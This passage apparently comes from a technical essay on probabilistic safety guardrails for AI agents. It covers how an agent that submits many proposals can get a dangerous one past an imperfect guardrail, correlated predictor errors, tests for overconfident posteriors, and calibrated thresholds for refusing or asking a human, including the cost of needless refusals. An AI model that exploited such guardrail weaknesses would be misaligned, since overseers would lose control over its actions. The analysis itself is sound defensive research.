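A guardrail that is accurate on typical proposals may still fail when an agent chooses what to submit. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one dangerous proposal in 1,000, and its errors are independent. If an agent submits 1,000 dangerous proposals, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. With 5,000 proposals, it is more than 99%.

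An agent can carry out a dangerous plan without intending harm. Suppose it submits ten safe plans and 1,000 dangerous ones to a guardrail, then carries out the approved plan with the highest expected reward. If the dangerous plans have higher expected rewards than the safe ones, the agent will carry out a dangerous plan about 63% of the time, even if the guardrail has an independent 99.9% chance of rejecting each one.

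The calculation assumes that the guardrail's errors are independent. If the 1,000 proposals are variations on one plan, the guardrail may get them all right or all wrong. The chance that any of them passes could then be as low as 0.1%, but the rejection of one version would give little reason to expect the guardrail to reject the next.

Selecting the lowest estimate can turn unbiased errors into a consistent underestimate. Suppose each of ten routes has a true cost of 30 and the safety limit is 25. A robot's estimates are correct on average, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 5. Each route has a 16% chance of appearing to meet the limit, but the chance that at least one of the ten appears to meet it is 82%. The lowest of the ten estimates averages about 22.

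In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) found a bias of this kind in agents that learn to maximize reward while keeping a cost below a limit. They tested two standard algorithms in several simulated environments and measured each policy's true cost by averaging over 1,000 episodes. Both algorithms consistently underestimated the cost during training, so high-cost states appeared safe and the agents violated their limits while exploring them.

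A fixed safety margin did not reliably solve the problem. Gao and colleagues developed a method that stores unsafe states and adds a penalty near them. When they replaced this penalty with a constant, raising the constant from 3 to 5 increased violations and reduced reward. The state-based penalty worked better, probably because it raised cost estimates mainly where they were too low. These algorithms used single cost estimates instead of posteriors, so the experiment shows the effect of selection but not of a narrow posterior.

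Epistemic caution covers the questions a system receives in use, which could include proposals chosen by an agent. But if the agent keeps changing its proposals to exploit the predictor's remaining errors, the mix of questions changes along with the predictor. Convergence on that changing mix is a much stronger assumption than convergence on ordinary questions.

### Harm that requires many mistakes

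Bengio and colleagues argue that the most serious harms would require many mistakes that fit together. In their example, a chatbot could cause severe psychological harm to 100 healthy users only by influencing them gradually over a long period. This takes 100 safety-critical replies per user, so a guardrail would have to misjudge 10,000 replies. If 1% of predictors with a given training loss made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

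Their theorem does not assume independence. It calls a predictor dangerous if using it with its guardrail would add more risk than the overall limit, A_safe, allows. It then states that

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad · R_shell.

If randomly initialized predictors are grouped by their loss, R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C_bad is an upper limit on how much training can multiply that share within a group. If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

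Bengio and colleagues expect C_bad to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers on the world, and so does not directly favour one that helps a harmful plan succeed. This is a good argument against a hidden scheme arising by chance, but neither number can be calculated directly in practice.

The argument does not apply to harms that need only one mistake, such as running a cracked pump at full pressure, or to honest, uncoordinated mistakes.

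### One bias behind many mistakes

Honest mistakes can still be correlated. Suppose 1% of predictors have lost the theory that constant reassurance can make a user dependent on a chatbot. These predictors misjudge all 10,000 replies, and the others misjudge none. The share of predictors that misjudge any single reply is still 1%, as in the original example, but the share that misjudge every reply is now also 1%, instead of 10^−20,000.

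Real predictors probably fall somewhere between these extremes, but some approximation errors are clearly shared. Mean-field inference can miss the same peak of a posterior on every run, and in the drug example it was too confident about every patient whose two doses moved in opposite directions. Both errors can occur without any intention to cause harm.

The formal theorem covers such a predictor if its errors make it dangerous, but the bound may no longer be small. According to an appendix to the paper, dangerous predictors may be much less rare if the harmful errors lie in directions that the training loss barely penalizes. Losing an improbable theory, such as the cracked pump, can be an error of this kind.

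Training could also make a shared bias more common without ever rewarding a harmful outcome. A network with limited capacity may learn common patterns first and neglect rare ones. If the neglected patterns include the main ways things go wrong, C_bad could be large.

Bengio and colleagues offer some protection against this by requiring that at least a fixed share of training questions concern harm, so that errors on those questions affect the loss. But if 5% of the questions concern harm and a bias affects 1% of those, the bias affects only one training question in 2,000.

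They also consider a predictor that systematically misunderstands a safety question. For example, it might interpret "harm" as only physical injury and rate every psychological harm as improbable. They argue that such a shared misunderstanding would usually conflict with what the predictor has learned about paraphrases, implications and contradictions, so training would penalize it. This argument is more convincing for common words in familiar situations than for interpretations that differ only about events the data never describe.

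Experiments could test how common shared biases are. Bengio and colleagues suggest training predictors from many random starting points and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare. However, the search might lack the same theory as the predictors, so finding none would not establish the claim.

### Changing the inference method

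Few experiments change only the inference method and count how often a system defers or refuses, though these would give the most direct evidence. The simulations by Benavoli and colleagues come closest, but they did not include an approximation that was deliberately too narrow.

A few experiments in robotics and driving measure safety under different approximations. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares three ways of sampling possible dynamics from a Gaussian process, with the same planner, penalty and number of samples. The choice made little difference to safety when the task was to swing up a pole on a cart. Two of the methods had no observed safety violations, and the third had only small ones. One of the two without violations, TS1, samples each step of a path separately. It might be expected to understate how far a system could drift, because independent errors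 tend to cancel over a long path.

Michelmore and colleagues compared three inference methods in a driving simulator. They trained networks to take the first exit of a roundabout in clear weather at noon, then tested them in other weather too. The table gives the estimated probability that the car stayed within its safety boundaries, with an error margin of 0.05.

| Inference method | Probability of staying safe |
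|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.77 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 0.91 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.58 |

The mean-field network drove more safely than the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network, even though Hamiltonian Monte Carlo should come closest to the exact posterior. Michelmore and colleagues attribute this to the wide variance under Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which sent more of the car's paths outside the boundaries. Monte Carlo dropout was the only method with a perfect score in the training conditions, but it failed badly in rain. The cars had no safety trigger, so this test measured how well each network drove but not how well it could detect danger.

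A separate test included a trigger that slowed or stopped the car when its network was uncertain. The car, controlled by the mean-field network, approached a stationary vehicle in unfamiliar conditions. The estimated probability of avoiding a collision was 0.00 without the trigger and 0.90 with it. In familiar conditions, the car with the trigger remained safe and never handed control to the driver, so the trigger did not make it too cautious there.

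The mean-field approximation may still have misstated the uncertainty. Michelmore and colleagues set the thresholds based on how uncertainty changed as the car approached the obstacle in simulation. A trigger tuned this way can work even if the uncertainty values are wrong, as long as they rise before a collision. But tuning it requires knowing which danger to simulate. Michelmore and colleagues reported the trigger's effect on safety only for the mean-field network, so the test does not show whether the other methods would have stopped the car more or less often.

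The gambling problem that Bengio and colleagues (2024) used to test their guardrails would allow a more direct comparison, because its exact posterior is known. Researchers could run the same guardrail on the same proposed actions, first with the exact posterior and then with several approximations, and count the dangerous actions that it blocks with the exact posterior but allows with an approximation.

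## Tests and corrections for posteriors that are too narrow

Researchers can rarely compare an approximate posterior q with the exact one, but they can test q on simulated cases in which they know the truth, or check it against the prior times the likelihood, which is proportional to the exact posterior. Both tests can catch a q that is too narrow, but neither can show that q has missed no part of the exact posterior.

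### Ranking a simulated truth

*Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) describes a test for any inference method whose model can generate data:

1. Draw a parameter value from the prior and treat it as the truth.
2. Simulate data from it.
3. Run the inference method on those data and take, say, 99 draws from q.
4. Count how many draws are below the truth. This is the truth's rank, from 0 to 99.

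After many repetitions, the tester plots a histogram of the ranks. If q is the exact posterior, every rank is equally likely and the histogram is flat. If q is too narrow, the true value often lies above or below most of the draws, and the histogram is U-shaped. In the beam example, where q was half as wide as the exact posterior, the true value would fall in the lowest tenth of the ranks 26% of the time instead of 10%, and equally often in the highest tenth. A q that is too wide produces a hump in the middle, and an off-centre q produces a slope.

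An expected-coverage test uses the same simulations but checks whether the truth falls inside q's credible region. For the half-width q, the results would be:

| Stated level | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual coverage | 26% | 48% | 67% |

According to *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026), coverage plots are much more sensitive than rank-based plots to a posterior of the wrong width, but they show errors in its centre less clearly. Both tests take little computation for an amortized network but a lot for most other methods.

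These tests draw the truth from the prior rather than from q, so they can reveal a theory that q has dropped, but only if the theory comes up often enough in the simulations. If q drops a theory with a prior of 2% and is otherwise correct, the coverage of its 95% regions falls to about 93%. The random error is about 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 simulations, but 2.2 points with 100, which would hide the fall in coverage. A theory with a prior of 1 in 10,000 has a 90% chance of never appearing in 1,000 simulations.

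Averaging can hide larger faults, as it did for the network that weighed crates. A q that always returns the prior also passes the test if the tester ranks only the parameters. Ranking the log-likelihood of the data instead exposes this fault because the log-likelihood depends on both the data and the parameters. The tester can rank any single number calculated from the parameters, so a guardrail's designer could rank the predicted probability of harm.

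*Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) focuses the test on the observed data. It draws the true parameter values for its simulations from q given those data, simulates new data from them, and reruns the inference on the observed and new data together. In a model with 50 groups of five observations, this test found a fault in a small region of the parameter space that the ordinary test missed even with many repetitions. The extra computation is negligible for amortized inference.

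Säilynoja and colleagues consider it very unlikely that a faulty method would remain consistent with itself as data are added. A method that drops a theory can be an exception. If q rules out a cracked pump, every simulated pump is sound and every new inference finds it sound, so the error can't be detected from the ranks.

All these tests assume that the simulator describes the world correctly. A posterior predictive check tests that assumption by drawing parameters from q, simulating data from them, and checking whether the real observation is typical of the simulated data. If it isn't, either q or the simulator may be wrong. But no check of this kind can determine an outcome that nobody observes, such as whether a refused action would have done harm.

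### Weighing q against the exact posterior

When the prior and likelihood are computable, a tester can take draws from q and calculate an importance ratio for each:

r = prior × likelihood ÷ q.

If q is exact, every draw has the same ratio. If q is too narrow, most ratios are a little low and a few, from q's thin tails, are very high. The effective sample size, (Σr)² / Σr², summarizes how uneven the ratios are, and dividing it by the number of draws gives a percentage. The ratios can also correct q, because weighting each draw by its ratio gives an estimate of the exact posterior.

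In the pump example, prior times likelihood was 0.72 for a sound pump and 0.08 for a cracked one. The table shows a typical set of 1,000 draws for three versions of q.

| Probability of a crack under q | Cracked pumps drawn | Ratios (sound, cracked) | Effective sample size | Corrected probability of a crack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (exact) | 100 | 0.80, 0.80 | 100% | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.73, 8.0 | 55% | 0.1 |
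| 0.0001 | 0 | 0.72, none | 100% | 0 |

The test detects the moderate error, and the weights correct it completely. The test gives the worst q a perfect score, because none of the draws include the theory to which q gives almost no probability.

Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Yes, but Did It Work?*, judge variational inference by fitting a curve to the largest ratios. The fit gives a number, k̂, that measures how heavy the upper tail is. They consider q close to the posterior when k̂ is below 0.5, imperfect but useful between 0.5 and 0.7, and unreliable above 0.7.

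These limits allow too much overconfidence for a guardrail. For a bell-shaped posterior and a q with the right centre, k equals 1 minus the square of the ratio of q's width to the correct width. A q with half the correct width has k = 0.75 and fails. At three quarters of the correct width, k is 0.44 and q passes comfortably, although it puts the risk that the beam fails below 85 tonnes at 2.5% instead of 7%. Yao and colleagues recommend reweighting the draws even when q passes, which would correct most of the error in this case.

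Other researchers have found that k̂ is a poor guide to accuracy. *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* (2019) reports a case in which an approximation with k̂ = 0.40 was less accurate than one with k̂ = 0.55, and uses k̂ only to decide whether reweighting will work. In *Variational Inference for Acceleration of SN Ia Photometric Distance Estimation with BayeSN* (2024), k̂ did not seem to be correlated with errors in the estimated distances to supernovae.

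### Searching for what q has lost

The last row of the pump table also describes real samplers. Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, constructed one with an effective sample size of 99% that missed 87% of the target's probability. Trained networks that found two of eight clusters had effective sample sizes between 91% and 97% but missed 78% to 87% of the probability. *Gradients should stay on Path* (2022) points out that an effective sample size calculated from the target's own samples would reveal the missing probability, but such samples may be very hard to obtain.

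The risk depends on how the network was trained. Xu's networks minimized KL(q ‖ p), which can be small even when q misses peaks. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* argues that a network trained on simulated pairs is unlikely to lose one peak and still fit the others well, because its loss penalizes giving too little probability to regions where the posterior has mass. The paper considers a high effective sample size one of the strongest checks available for such networks.

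Xu's alternative searches the target directly. It starts an optimizer from many random points, estimates the probability around each peak from its height and curvature, and compares this with the share of the sampler's draws near that peak. On artificial targets, the method estimated the probability the sampler had missed to within 0.1 percentage points, using 2.7% of the computing needed for training. It also compares the result with that of a search a quarter as large, and gives a warning if the larger search found many more peaks or much more probability.

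Across 60 tests, the method cleared 16 estimates, of which 15 were accurate to within one percentage point. It flagged the other 44, many of them needlessly. In one failure, both searches found the same four of eight peaks, and the estimate was off by 29 percentage points.

Xu also proves that no finite search can guarantee that nothing is missing. For any set of points the search evaluates, there is another target that is almost the same at those points but has nearly all its probability elsewhere. If each start has a 1-in-10,000 chance of reaching a peak, 1,024 starts will all miss it 90% of the time. The method also needs gradients and curvature, which don't exist for theories expressed as programs or causal graphs.

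### Training for caution

The easiest correction is to use an ensemble of separately trained networks. In experiments by Hermans and colleagues, ensembles raised coverage, though not always enough. Larger ensembles raised it further, but an ensemble of five takes about five times as much training as a single network. Bagging, which trains each network on a different resampling of the data, did not always raise coverage, perhaps because each network learned from fewer distinct examples.

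Averaging can also hide a correct warning. Suppose one of five networks gives the exact risk in the hospital example, 0.031, and the other four have lost the theory that the update stops the drug pumps and estimate 0.013. The average is 0.017, so a guardrail with a risk threshold C of 0.02 allows the update. A guardrail that used the highest of the five estimates would refuse it. If all five networks had lost that theory, both guardrails would allow the update.

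Delaunoy develops balancing, which changes the training loss instead. In neural ratio estimation, the ideal classifier's average outputs on matching and mismatched pairs of parameters and data add up to 1, and balancing penalizes any departure from that sum. Among the classifiers that satisfy the condition, those more confident than the ideal one tend to have a higher loss, so training favours cautious classifiers. In Delaunoy's experiments, balanced methods were often underconfident or close to calibrated.

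The penalty works less well when simulations are scarce. For simulators that need a lot of computation, Delaunoy proposes Bayesian neural networks with a prior designed for this kind of inference, and these networks also reduced overconfidence.

For variational inference, a designer can choose a divergence that penalizes missing probability more heavily. Minimizing KL(p ‖ q) for the two crates on one scale gives each weight the correct variance, but q still treats the weights as independent. The estimated chance of overloading the crane is then 1.7% instead of the exact 6%, and the estimated chance of tipping the beam is 48% instead of 2.5%. With C at 5%, the guardrail still makes both original mistakes, and the needless refusal looks far more justified than before. *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* also found that a method using a divergence that favors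 wider tails could produce a poor approximation that k̂ did not detect.

Tempering flattens a distribution by raising its probabilities to a power below 1 and rescaling them to add up to 1. Designers can start training on a flattened posterior, whose peaks are easier to find, and restore the original shape in stages. *Mitigating mode collapse in normalizing flows by annealing with an adaptive schedule* (2025) uses 800 training steps at each stage, so more stages mean more training steps. Without the stages, at least one of three training runs lost peaks. The paper takes a high effective sample size as a sign that its samples represent the target, but Xu's example shows that a high effective sample size isn't sufficient evidence of this.

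Designers can also flatten the finished posterior. In the hospital example, the overconfident approximation squared every probability, and raising the results to the power of one half would restore 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 exactly. But the designers have to know the right power, and a theory with zero probability stays at zero at any power.

For an amortized method, the designer can instead use a coverage test to relabel the credible regions. If q has half the correct width, its 99.99% region has about 95% coverage, so the designer relabels it as the 95% region. The coverage test measures only average coverage, so the relabelled regions are correct only on average.

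### Spending more time on each answer

A system can also start with a fast amortized answer and improve it with extra sampling. In *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference* (2022), a network proposes the masses and other properties of colliding objects, usually in under a minute, and importance ratios then correct its errors. The method performed well on most events, and a low effective sample size flagged the failures.

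The correction can take a lot of computation when the first answer is poor. *Simulation-based Inference for Gravitational Waves from Binary Neutron Stars* (2026) applied it to the simulated event with the worst estimate of mass. The error fell from 0.355 to about 0.01 bits on a measure of distance between distributions that runs from 0 to 1 bit. The network produced a million draws in 80 seconds, but they were equivalent to only about 2,000 independent draws, and the correction took about 12 hours of processor time.

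Retraining the network for each event can make the draws more useful. In *Tuning neural posterior estimation for gravitational wave inference*, Kolmus, Janquart and colleagues (2024) raised the average share of effective draws from nearly zero to between 10% and 80% within ten minutes. That is fast enough for studying a black hole, but too slow for approving each action of an agent that proposes one every second. A guardrail might reserve the extra computing for consequential actions, though it would have to identify them without relying on the estimate it was trying to correct.

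Combining trained networks with conventional sampling doesn't always save time. In the model of students' mathematics scores, a conventional sampler was 10.4 times faster than the method of Stevenson and colleagues. But in a model of bicycle hire, where the likelihood took a lot of computation, their method was more than three times as efficient as a standard sampler when the number of stations was larger.

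### Setting the threshold from reviewed cases

Conformal methods leave the model unchanged and use its results on cases with known answers to decide when to trust it. Suppose an AI sorts videos into safe and hazardous, and people have reviewed 999 of them. Each reviewed video gets a score equal to the AI's confidence if the AI was wrong, and zero if it was right. The threshold is the 50th highest score, and the AI decides alone only when its confidence is above that threshold.

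If the next video comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is among the top 50 is therefore at most 5%, and so is the chance that the AI decides alone and is wrong. This holds even if the AI's confidence is badly calibrated. An AI that is 99% confident in its mistakes gets a threshold near 99%, so its overconfidence makes it ask more questions rather than make more errors.

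The number of reviewed cases limits how strict the guarantee can be. To keep the error rate below 1 in 1,000, this method needs at least 999 reviewed cases. With fewer, no threshold qualifies, so the AI must always ask.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Careful Judge*, extend the idea to a system called CARE that learns from the answers it receives. This is harder because each answer changes the model, and the reviewed cases are no longer a random sample. CARE has four main components:

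- A Gaussian process learns how the AI's judgments differ from people's and corrects both its predictions and its confidence.
- Copies of the model, each trained without some of the reviewed cases, provide scores for the cases they have not seen.
- Weights compensate for how the system selected the cases for review.
- The threshold rises where the copies disagree or are less confident than the main model.

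Zhang and colleagues prove that, at any given time, the probability of a wrong final decision is at most the chosen limit. The Gaussian process uses an approximate posterior, but the proof doesn't require that posterior to be accurate, because the threshold depends on how often confident predictions turned out to be wrong. CARE can also allow for approximate weights and scores. If the limit is 5% and the weights may be off by 0.005 in total variation distance, the system uses the 98th percentile of the scores instead of the 97.5th. If the scores may be up to 0.01 too low, it adds 0.01 to each score. Both corrections require knowing how large the error could be, as does the safety margin for a guardrail.

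The team tested CARE on driving, hate speech, robot tool use and workplace hazards. On the workplace videos with a 5% limit, CARE sent 21.7% of cases to a person, while a conformal method that didn't correct the AI's predictions sent 57.1%. The share sent by the conformal method was 28 percentage points higher when it used the AI's overconfident stated confidence instead of confidence calculated from the AI's predictions. CARE sent about the same share with either.

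The guarantee assumes that the human answer is always correct, and the tests used benchmark labels in place of real reviewers. The guarantee also counts a missed hazard and a false alarm as equal errors. If only 2% of actions are harmful, a system that approves everything meets a 5% error limit without ever asking a human. A guardrail would need a separate limit on missed harm, which would require enough reviewed examples of harmful actions.

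The limit applies only to the average over all cases. An AI that is wrong about 2% of familiar cases and 30% of unfamiliar ones has an overall error rate of 4.8% if one case in ten is unfamiliar. In the driving test, CARE's average error stayed below 5% in each of six kinds of traffic situation, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

If half the cases became unfamiliar, the same AI's error rate would rise to 16%. The guarantee would no longer apply, because it assumes every case comes from the same distribution. An agent that searches for proposals the guardrail will approve also changes the mix of cases. Designers who know how the mix has changed can reweight the old cases to match. Other conformal methods allow for arbitrary changes but often control only the average error over time, so they may permit a run of errors during an unfamiliar week.

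### Coverage for every possible truth

The Frequentist-Bayes procedure of Carzon and colleagues gives a stronger guarantee, for regions that contain the truth at the stated rate whatever the truth is. It has four steps:

1. Train a network to produce q, and use q's density at a parameter value as that value's plausibility score.
2. For each parameter value, use calibration data generated under that value to learn which scores are normal when it is true.
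3. For a new observation, keep every value whose score is not unusually low by its own standard. A 95% region excludes only scores in the lowest 5%.
4. Use separate data to check the coverage at each value.

In the earlier example with a standard Gaussian prior and one measurement with a noise of 1, the ordinary 95% range includes every value within 1.4 of the posterior mean. It covers a true value of 3 only 41% of the time. The procedure learns that the posterior mean is often much lower than 3 when the truth is 3, so it keeps 3 in the range whenever the mean is within 2.3 of it, which raises the coverage to 95%. It keeps 0 only when the mean is within about 1 of it, because the ordinary range was wider than necessary there.

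The procedure can even restore a hypothesis that q has ruled out. If q always assigns zero probability to a crack in the pump, then zero is a normal score when the pump is cracked, and the procedure keeps the crack hypothesis in the region. But this requires data on cracked pumps, so someone must already have thought of cracks as a possibility.

The proof requires a calibration set that is large enough, covers the parameter values of interest, and comes from the same physical process as the new cases. The guarantee still holds if the mix of parameter values changes, which is an advantage over ordinary conformal methods. For example, if cracked pumps become more common, coverage stays at 95% for both sound and cracked pumps. The guarantee fails if a new sensor changes the readings a cracked pump produces.

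When the training data match the new cases, the regions are also the smallest on average of any with this guarantee. In the study of stars, an estimator trained on a biased selection had almost no coverage in parts of the parameter space, and the procedure restored 90% coverage throughout the space.

The result is a region rather than a probability of harm. A guardrail could use the highest predicted harm in that region, much as the worst-case rule uses the highest harm predicted by any of its plausible theories. But few of the theories relevant to a new kind of AI action would have calibration data.

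### Making an assistant ask more often

The file-clearing assistant estimated that deleting the files would save its user an hour, with a standard deviation σ of 0.5 hours, and calculated that a three-minute question wasn't worthwhile. Its designer could double σ, shorten the question, or require the assistant to ask before every deletion. The table compares the average effect of each change with that of deleting the files without asking, for each σ that might be correct.

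| Change | Exact σ is 1 | Exact σ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Double σ | Gains 2 minutes | Loses 2.7 minutes |
| Always ask | Gains 2 minutes | Loses 2.7 minutes |
| Shorten the question to 9 seconds | Gains 4.9 minutes | Gains 6 seconds |

The shorter question is best in both cases, but it stops helping if the assistant's belief narrows much further.

Doubling σ and always asking have the same effect here, but they would differ if the assistant expected to save three hours. It then wouldn't ask even with σ doubled, because a veto would be so unlikely. Doubling avoids questions when the answer seems obvious, but it still relies on the assistant's own average, which could be wrong. A fixed rule to always ask doesn't depend on q. It suits actions that are easy to identify and hard to undo, such as deleting files, but it covers only the actions someone has listed.

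When each question takes three minutes, a fixed rule is worthwhile on average only if the larger σ is correct in more than 58% of cases. Even when σ is really 1, the rule stops being worthwhile once the user answers wrongly more than about 3% of the time, and users who see the same question every day may start approving everything. A threshold calibrated on past answers, like CARE's, is a compromise, because it responds to the assistant's actual mistakes and lets the assistant ask less as it improves.

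### Making a guardrail refuse more often

Lowering the risk threshold C is simple but imprecise. The overconfident guardrail in the hospital example estimated the risk of the update at 0.0107. A threshold between 0.010 and 0.0107 would stop that update, but a threshold below 0.010 would also stop every update that was certainly routine.

Lowering the plausibility cut-off α would also restore the refusal under the worst-case rule. This correction is better targeted, because it affects only actions that are dangerous according to some theory. But it keeps far-fetched theories in the set too, which made the guardrail in the exploding-bandit experiment reject almost everything.

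Abstaining by default relies less on q. The guardrail approves only the kinds of action that people have already examined and sends the rest for review. The earlier guardrail, which assessed 10,000 actions a month, missed ten of the 20 dangerous ones and needlessly refused 290 harmless ones. Suppose an approved list covered 95% of the harmless actions and none of the dangerous ones. The guardrail would then stop all 20 dangerous actions and about 499 harmless ones. The 209 extra needless refusals would prevent an average of half an accident a month, or one accident for about every 420 extra refusals. That would be worthwhile if the accident were a patient's death, but not if it were a misplaced file. Abstaining can also cause harm, for instance by delaying an urgent repair.

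Other checks don't use the model's uncertainty. The hospital could install the update on one spare pump first. If the fault theory is true, that pump has a 90% chance of stopping, whatever probability the guardrail assigned to the theory. An engineer could also set a hard limit on pump pressure, or a separate program could block any command that disables an alarm. Such checks take time and cover only the dangers that someone thought to test or prohibit. But they can work even when the theory is missing from q, unlike any adjustment to C or α.

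A cautious guardrail protects people only while staff keep using it. If a guardrail stops 90% of dangerous actions when it is on, but is so disruptive that staff bypass it half the time, it stops only 45% overall, less than a guardrail that stops 60% and stays on. It may do even worse if staff bypass it mainly for unusual actions.

Published measurements rarely show this trade-off directly. CARE's tests measure how many questions people answer at a given error rate, but they combine missed hazards with false alarms. The trade-off is clearer in the results for Xu's method, which withheld approval from 44 of 60 estimates and still approved one that was wrong. A designer choosing a guardrail's threshold would need to know how many dangerous actions get through, how many harmless ones the guardrail stops, and how often people override it.
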